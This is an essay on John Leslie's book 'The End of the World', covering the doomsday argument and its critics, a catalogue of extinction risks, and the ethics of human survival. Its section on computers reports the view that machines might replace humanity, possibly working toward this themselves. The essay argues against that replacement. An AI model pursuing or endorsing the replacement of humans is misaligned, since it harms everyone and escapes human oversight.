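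Olum shows that the objection does not depend on souls. He considers a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On Leslie's reasoning, you should be 99 per cent sure that the coin landed heads, but Olum thinks you should be 50 per cent sure.

He compares the story with two experiments on people from a large pool. In the first, the organisers choose everyone at random, so being chosen is already evidence of tails, and the low room number cancels it. In the second, they have promised you a place whichever way the coin lands, so the low number is strong evidence of heads. Leslie's answer is right for the second experiment. But the organisers can promise places to at most ten people, since heads leaves room for only ten, whereas everyone in God's rooms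 can reason exactly as you do. To resist this powerful argument, Leslie has to say that existing is not like being chosen, even from a pool that contains no souls.

Leslie's use of bets is also awkward here. If God repeated the toss many times, about half the people in low-numbered rooms would be there because of heads, and anyone who bet at Leslie's odds would lose heavily. Leslie accepts this, but says we should not estimate probabilities in such cases by asking which bets would pay off over endless repetitions. He could say that the emerald story is different because it counts bets within a single experiment. But a reader persuaded by counting winners and losers in that story may wonder why we shouldn't also count them across repeated experiments.

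The self-indication assumption has serious problems of its own. Leslie's counterexample is a theory, due to the astrophysicist Marochnik, that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. If we discovered that the Sun is at about that distance, we would surely take this as strong support for the theory. Yet under the self-indication assumption, the theory has already lost probability for predicting so few observers, and the discovery only reverses that loss. The theory ends up no more probable than it was before we considered the number of observers. Olum accepts this and admits that it is counterintuitive.

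Bostrom describes a more extreme case, in which a "presumptuous philosopher" tells physicists not to bother testing two cosmological theories because one predicts a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times as likely. Olum largely accepts this reasoning too, though he suggests that theories of very large universes may deserve low prior probabilities.

In October 2026, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defended the same shift towards smaller totals that Leslie had argued for. They describe a reasoner called Alice by everything she remembers, including her birth rank. If N humans will ever live, and N is at least as large as Alice's birth rank, then there is some tiny chance, ε, that the person with that rank matches her in every detail. There is also a chance of 1/N that she is the one picked if someone picks a human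 at random:

probability of Alice's evidence = ε × 1/N.

Since ε is the same on every hypothesis, the evidence favours smaller totals in proportion to 1/N. Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* keeps ε but leaves out the random pick. On this approach, our birth rank only rules out totals smaller than itself.

Brewer and colleagues explain the pick by imagining a computer simulation that reports the details of one being, chosen at random, if it produces any. The simulation reports one being whether it has produced ten or ten trillion, so the analogy assumes what Dieks and Olum deny. The better reason for including the pick is that leaving it out has odd consequences. If Alice had spent her whole life in a cell and knew little except that she existed, Neal's method would make her 99.9 per cent sure, on one common choice of priors, that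 life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. She would be reasoning like the presumptuous philosopher, who may or may not be mistaken. Neither side can avoid odd conclusions, since Brewer and colleagues accept that the last human alive should lower her estimate of how many people had lived before her.

### Greenberg's dilemma

The philosopher Mark Greenberg reviewed *The End of the World* for the London Review of Books in 1999. He called the doomsday argument a "probabilistic illusion" that depends on a loose idea of being typical.

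Greenberg starts by observing that the urn reasoning works only if someone draws the ball at random and ball number 3 is in the urn on both hypotheses. If an urn of ten balls could contain any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, drawing number 3 would be no evidence that there are only ten balls, because number 3 had just a one in ten chance of being among them.

He then presents Leslie with a dilemma. If you could have been born at any point in a history of thousands of billions of people, you cannot assume that you would still have existed if only 100 billion people had ever lived, and the shift disappears. If you would have been born exactly where you were however long history went on, your position was equally likely on both hypotheses, and there was no shift to begin with.

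Leslie replied that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, he added that a vast future population would make you exceptionally early even if you could not have been born later. This is true but doesn't help his argument, because if your position was fixed, calling it unlikely that you are so early just means calling a vast future unlikely, which is what Leslie had to prove. His first reply is better. You can consistently take your existence for granted and treat only your rank as random, and Brewer and colleagues do something very similar. But Greenberg is right that drawing balls from urns gives us no reason to do this.

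Sober (2003) makes a related criticism in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*. He says that Leslie relies on a substantive assumption about the process that led to our observations, and that such assumptions have testable consequences.

Greenberg also complains that no observation could make Doom Soon less likely, since people at any time in history could make the same argument. This is true only if each generation redefines "soon". If the hypothesis is that only 200 billion people will ever live, the 300 billionth person will know it is false.

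### Which observers to count

The argument requires a reference class, the group of observers of which one treats oneself as a random member. It could be our species, all thinking beings, or people who have heard of the doomsday argument. Neal thinks the need for a reference class is the argument's biggest problem. He points out that different definitions of *Homo sapiens* could easily change the probabilities by a factor of ten.

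Leslie doubts that much depends on the choice of reference class. In passages Bostrom quotes, Leslie says we may count three-armed or godlike descendants as human if we are interested in their survival, and leave them out if we are not. He thinks a warning about the next few centuries need only consider ordinary humans, because people are unlikely by then to have transferred human thought to machines they would call human. Bostrom replies that many people who have thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If our successors did not belong to the reference class, the argument could be correct and its conclusion could come true without any catastrophe.

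A narrow class can also produce absurd results. Suppose the class is everyone born in the same week as you or later. You are among its first members, so a calculation made at your birth might seem to give reason to expect humanity to end within days. Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, says we should adjust our priors to suit the class. The probability that humanity will end in the week of your birth is tiny to begin with, and it stays small after the calculation.

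Bostrom shows that this does not work in general. Suppose you think humanity has a 25 per cent chance of dying out before 2100, and you also think there will be people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA for exactly as long as humanity lasts. You can run the argument with all humans, or only with people who know about Crick and Watson. If humanity has a long future, you are much earlier in the second group than in the first, because the second has existed only since 1953. The second calculation therefore gives a higher probability of extinction before 2100, even though the hypothesis and your prior are the same in both. This seems decisive against Leslie's claim that we can choose the class freely, but there may still be one correct class.

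Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class is harmless so long as the class is large enough to cover the question. Alice can reason about *Homo sapiens* or the whole genus *Homo*, and the evidence will favour smaller totals for the group she chooses in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total. But the choice can make a great difference to what she should think about humans. Suppose that 1,000 trillion non-human observers exist whatever happens to us. If we count only humans, our birth rank is 1,000 times as likely on a human total of 200 billion as on one of 200 trillion, and a 5 per cent prior for the smaller total rises to 98 per cent. If we count all observers, our rank is only about 1.2 times as likely on the smaller total, and the prior rises to 6 per cent. Olum objects to any method that makes our prospects depend in this way on civilisations too far away ever to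 affect us.

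## Extinction risks, thinking machines and the ethics of survival

The doomsday argument can only multiply a risk of extinction that we have already estimated in some other way. Leslie spends the first three of the seven chapters of *The End of the World* on that estimate, which came to 5 per cent, and another on why anyone should want human history to continue. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, confirms from a private exchange with Leslie that he raised the estimate to no more than 30 per cent in response to the doomsday argument, because the world may well be indeterministic.

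### The dangers

Ronald Bracewell's review in Times Higher Education reproduces Leslie's list, which has twenty-three entries before it gets to philosophy:

- Well-recognised risks: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution, and disease.
- Natural disasters that people often overlook: volcanic eruptions, asteroids and comets, an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud, a nearby supernova, other huge explosions in space, the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system, and "something-we-know-not-what".
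- Man-made disasters that people often overlook: unwillingness to rear children, accidents with genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers or some other crucial technology, a new big bang in a laboratory, an all-destroying phase transition, extraterrestrials (an odd thing to call man-made), and another entry for the unknown.
- Risks from philosophy: some religious ideas, Schopenhauer's pessimism, negative utilitarianism, which tells us only to reduce suffering, and the prisoner's dilemma.

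In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The dilemma is presumably on the list because two nuclear powers could reason their way to disaster like this. Leslie's last chapter discusses it together with nuclear revenge.

Leslie did not calculate a total from these entries. He explained that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent", which Bracewell thought a poor excuse, since actuaries combine risks of death all the time. Bracewell is right about the mathematics. If there were twenty independent dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, adding them would give an absurd 200 per cent. The correct method is to multiply the chances of escaping each one:

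1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88 per cent.

But the dangers Leslie describes are not independent, since a nuclear war would make epidemics more likely. Most of the individual figures would also be guesses. An overall guess may be no worse than a product of twenty separate ones, though it is harder to criticise because readers cannot see how much each danger contributes.

Leslie briefly describes many of the dangers in the article he published a month before the book. The Soviet Union had collapsed but its nuclear bombs remained, and he thought an accidental nuclear war might be more likely than ever. A country might use gene splicing to make a new disease and vaccinate its own people, only for the vaccine to fail. A naturally occurring disease might be as bad. When myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 infected rabbits.

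A human disease that deadly would be the worst catastrophe in history, but if it spared two in every thousand of the 5.7 billion people alive in 1996, more than eleven million would survive. Much of the list raises the same difficulty, because killing everyone is far harder than killing most people. For pollution, Leslie answers that some of its effects reach the whole planet. He feared for the ozone layer because we "cannot cover the world's plants and animals with sunburn cream", and because ocean life depends on plankton that ultraviolet light could harm. Governments have since phased out most of the gases responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. He also feared a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming releases methane from the land and the seabed, and the methane causes more warming.

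Some of Leslie's population figures were doubtful even then. He wrote that the world's population was doubling every 35 years, which requires growth of 2 per cent a year. Bracewell's figure for 1996 was 1.4 per cent, which means doubling in about 50 years. Leslie also worried about too few births. John J. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, reports his claim that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. German women were having about 1.25 children each, which makes each generation roughly three-fifths the size of the last and would still leave several million people after thirteen generations.

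Natural disasters probably deserve less weight than the length of the list suggests. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that our species has survived eruptions and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to cause our extinction soon. Such a long survival is much more likely if the risk per century is low, even though any species that looks back will find that it has survived. We have no comparable record of surviving engineered viruses.

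### The accelerator disaster

Two of the man-made disasters might start in a particle accelerator. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth and one another for billions of years, so if such collisions could destroy the world, they would have done so by now. Leslie accepts this kind of argument, but asks whether the natural collisions are like the artificial ones.

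In one scenario, an accelerator produces a small lump of quark matter, a dense form of matter in which quarks are not confined inside separate protons and neutrons. The lump turns whatever it touches into more quark matter until it has consumed the Earth. Physicists expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter, but Leslie says nobody could yet be sure. He also thinks the cosmic rays may be poor evidence that accelerators are safe, because they would produce only minuscule lumps, high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they touched enough matter to grow.

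The Moon's survival partly answers Leslie, since it has almost no atmosphere and cosmic rays hit its rock directly. But a lump made by a cosmic ray would be travelling very fast and might break up in the rock, whereas two beams meeting head-on in an accelerator could leave a lump almost at rest.

The other scenario concerns empty space. Some physicists think that space is filled with a field in a state like that of a ball trapped in a hollow partway down a hill. A violent enough collision could knock the field out of this state within a tiny bubble. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying the galaxy and spreading beyond it.

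Cosmic rays are more reassuring here. Some carry as much energy as a rifle bullet, and even their head-on collisions have not set off the disaster, so an accelerator that produces weaker collisions should be safe. But this argument does not cover collisions more energetic than any in nature, and Leslie reports that some physicists expected accelerators to reach the dangerous energies within two centuries.

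Reilly called it "pretty clear that the danger is chimerical", but he declined to go into the physics. Leslie's more careful position seems right. The record of cosmic rays is a good reason not to worry about the accelerators of 1996, but it doesn't justify promising that no accelerator could ever be dangerous.

### Computers

Nanotechnology might one day lead to a "grey goo calamity", in which tiny machines make endless copies of themselves. Leslie thought this was probably two or three centuries away. Among new technologies, he considered full-sized computers "the main threat in the near future", though he did not claim that they were more dangerous than nuclear or biological war.

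Leslie saw three ways computers threaten us. They control nuclear weapons to a degree that governments keep secret. They also run information systems that society increasingly depends on and that might break down catastrophically. Finally, they might replace us.

When Smith criticised the point about breakdowns, Leslie replied by citing a press report on the millennium bug, the fault that would make older computers misread the year 2000. The most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframes would crash and whole societies would be paralysed, and the US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. None of this happened, perhaps partly because organisations spent so much on repairs. A society can be paralysed without going extinct, and the danger of extinction comes mainly from the weapons, so this threat is largely the same as the one before it.

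Replacement by machines is a different kind of threat. Leslie reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate published that month by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

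Several of the researchers Leslie had in mind thought it might be good if computers replaced all humans, because computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. At least one had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers might soon be doing so themselves. His article gives no names, but the roboticist Hans Moravec held a view of this sort. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999), Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and suggested that humans exist to serve as an interim stage of evolution.

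Leslie suspected that bad philosophy lay behind the view that machines could acceptably replace humans. He thought it "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, "no matter how smart", and believed that only a conscious being can have a life worth living. If the machines felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with their inventions without enjoying any of it. Replacing humans with them would then be as great a loss as a plague that killed everyone and left nothing behind.

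In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) calls extinction "terminal" if our species disappears forever, and "final" if it also leaves no worthy successors. Human extinction in Moravec's future would be terminal but not final, unless Leslie's doubt is correct.

Leslie neither showed nor claimed to have shown that computers cannot be conscious. The Los Angeles Times article describes Moravec and others as assuming that brains and computers work in nearly the same way. Someone who believes this will expect a machine that does everything a brain does to have the same feelings. But replacing all humans with machines is irreversible, so even a moderate doubt about whether machines would be conscious is a strong reason not to do it. If the optimists are right that machines can be happy, we can create happy machines without replacing humans.

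### Why extinction would be a tragedy

Leslie regarded some ethical theories as "yet another threat to our survival, assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". He had been arguing against them at least since *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983). There he disputes the view that the absence of life could not be sad, because nobody would be there to be sad about it, and the view that extinction would be an improvement, since living can be nasty.

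By 1996 Leslie was also arguing against two other groups of philosophers. Some think the whole purpose of ethics is to reduce conflict among whatever people exist. Others say that merely possible people, who will never exist if we destroy the ozone layer, cannot have anything as real as a right to be born.

Suppose everyone now alive freely decides not to have children. They live long, contented lives, and the last of them dies peacefully. There is no conflict, and nobody has violated anyone's rights. If ethics is only about conflicts, or only about people who exist, it is hard to say what has gone wrong.

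Leslie thinks a great deal has gone wrong in the peaceful extinction, because many good lives that could have existed never will. He can agree that nobody has a right to be born, because he thinks the existence of something good is ethically required even if no one has a claim to it. He says the same about the existence of the world. A reader who believes that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone will not be persuaded. But that reader has to accept that the extinction is no loss at all, which most people find hard to believe.

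According to Reilly, Leslie singles out John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for attack in the book. He complains that Rawls's ideal of fairness requires equal treatment without requiring anyone to improve people's overall well-being. This is not quite fair to Rawls, who wanted society to make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Leslie is more convincing when he objects that principles for treating people fairly do not imply that there should be any people, since a world without people would violate none of them.

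The second group from 1983 is harder to answer. Any large population will include some people whose lives are miserable, and Reilly notes that some ethicists conclude it would be better to have no population. Leslie must argue that happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, and that the good in the world as a whole can likewise outweigh the bad if the world's goodness explains its existence. Reilly admired how the book connects the two questions.

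The philosopher Jan Narveson took the opposing view. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) quotes his famous line that he was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The simplest version of this neutrality is inconsistent. Suppose a couple could have no child, a fairly happy child, or the same child with a much happier life. If having the child is exactly as good as not having it, whichever life it has, then the two lives are equally good. But the happier life is plainly better.

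Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends a restricted neutrality that avoids this result. Adding a happy person is neutral only if no other outcome would have been better for that person. The couple need not have a child, but if they have one, they should not choose the worse life for it. This removes the inconsistency but does not support Leslie's position, because adding people who have the best lives available to them still makes the world no better.

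Leslie's position also has a gap. He separates what is ethically required from what anyone has a duty to do, yet in *Risking human extinction* he lists the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race in existence among the threats to humanity. The loss of all future lives might well give us a duty to cut pollution, but it is much less clear that it could give people a duty to have children they do not want.

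### Tännsjö's objection

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö agreed with the book's main thrust. But in *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) found the doomsday argument unconvincing and complained that Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion.

The Repugnant Conclusion is Derek Parfit's name for a consequence of the total view, on which one population is better than another if it contains more well-being in all. Suppose ten billion people have superb lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, for a total of 1,000 billion. If 1,100 billion people instead had lives barely worth living, at one unit each, their total would be 1,100 billion, so the total view ranks the second population higher. However good the first population's lives are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would rank above it.

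Leslie faces this problem because he thinks the absence of good lives is a loss. If each missing life counts, and a barely good life counts a little, then enough barely good lives seem able to outweigh anything.

Tännsjö criticised Leslie for not confronting the repugnant conclusion, but did not recommend that he give up his view of extinction. In *Who Cares?* (2021), Tännsjö himself argues that it is of the utmost importance for happy life to continue, and that in theory we need a total view, including its repugnant conclusion, to recognise this.

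Tännsjö probably overstates how much we need the total view. For example, we could count a life as improving the world only if it is worth more than 10 units. The 1,100 billion people would then make the world worse, while the extinction of people with superb lives would still be a terrible loss. But creating someone with a life worth 5 units would also make the world worse, even though that person is glad to be alive. Every known alternative to the total view has some unwelcome consequence like this, and Leslie would have had to choose one.

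Leslie does not seem to have replied. Later in 1997 he cited Tännsjö's notice in an article for the same journal, *Inquiry*, but in that article, *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (Leslie, 1997), he defends the doomsday argument against a different objection. He argues that when people are divided at random into a large group and a small one, members of both groups can have equally good reason to think they are in the large one.

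### Reception and influence

Reviewers mostly preferred Leslie's survey of dangers to the doomsday argument, which was supposed to magnify them. John Allemang, reviewing *The End of the World* for Quill and Quire in May 1996, praised its up-to-date detail on subjects such as false alarms in military detection systems, but thought Leslie gave the doomsday argument too much space. Reilly found the book "a bit of a mess", with its disasters presented in no clear order, but considered the chapter on ethics by far its most valuable part. Lubbock, in *The Odds on Doomsday*, found the writing terse and not altogether easy, but thought Leslie had moved the end of the world out of fantasy and into "the world of logic, numbers, and possibilities for intelligent action".

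Philosophers disagreed sharply about the doomsday argument. Mark Greenberg, in the London Review of Books, called Leslie a sophisticated philosopher of science but rejected the argument completely. Antony Flew, whose 1997 review Smith quotes, found it "manifestly valid" and said no more about it. Smith's critical notice covers both the physical dangers and the probability theory, and Leslie commented on a draft. Routledge advertises the book with praise from the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, probably taken from Smith's notice, for its "originality and boldness of thought".

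Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics and later the best-known theorist of existential risk, was an early enthusiast. In July 1997, in a message headed *The Doomsday Argument*, he cited Leslie's book and called the argument a potential refutation of the core of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. If humanity is likely to end soon, there will be little time for that. A year later, in a discussion of the book, Bostrom wrote that probably nothing so important had appeared in philosophy for a long time. He added that the argument was the subject of his current research, though he did not say that Leslie had started him on it.

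By 2009, Bostrom considered *The End of the World* one of only three serious books on existential risk, alongside those by the astronomer Martin Rees and the legal scholar Richard Posner. He found it unsettling that people who had studied the subject agreed that the risk was serious. But he suspected a publication bias, since people who think humanity is fairly safe are less likely to write books about its extinction.

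Beard and Torres name Leslie and Rees as the most notable of the many people whose work helped found existential risk studies, though they date the field to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. They also say that Leslie and Bostrom both sort risks by cause, so that researchers can trace how each cause would lead to disaster and look for ways to interrupt it. They think this method works only when a disaster has a few causes that are simple enough to model. That is a fair criticism of much of Leslie's list, but the list also includes the breakdown of complex systems and two entries for unknown dangers.
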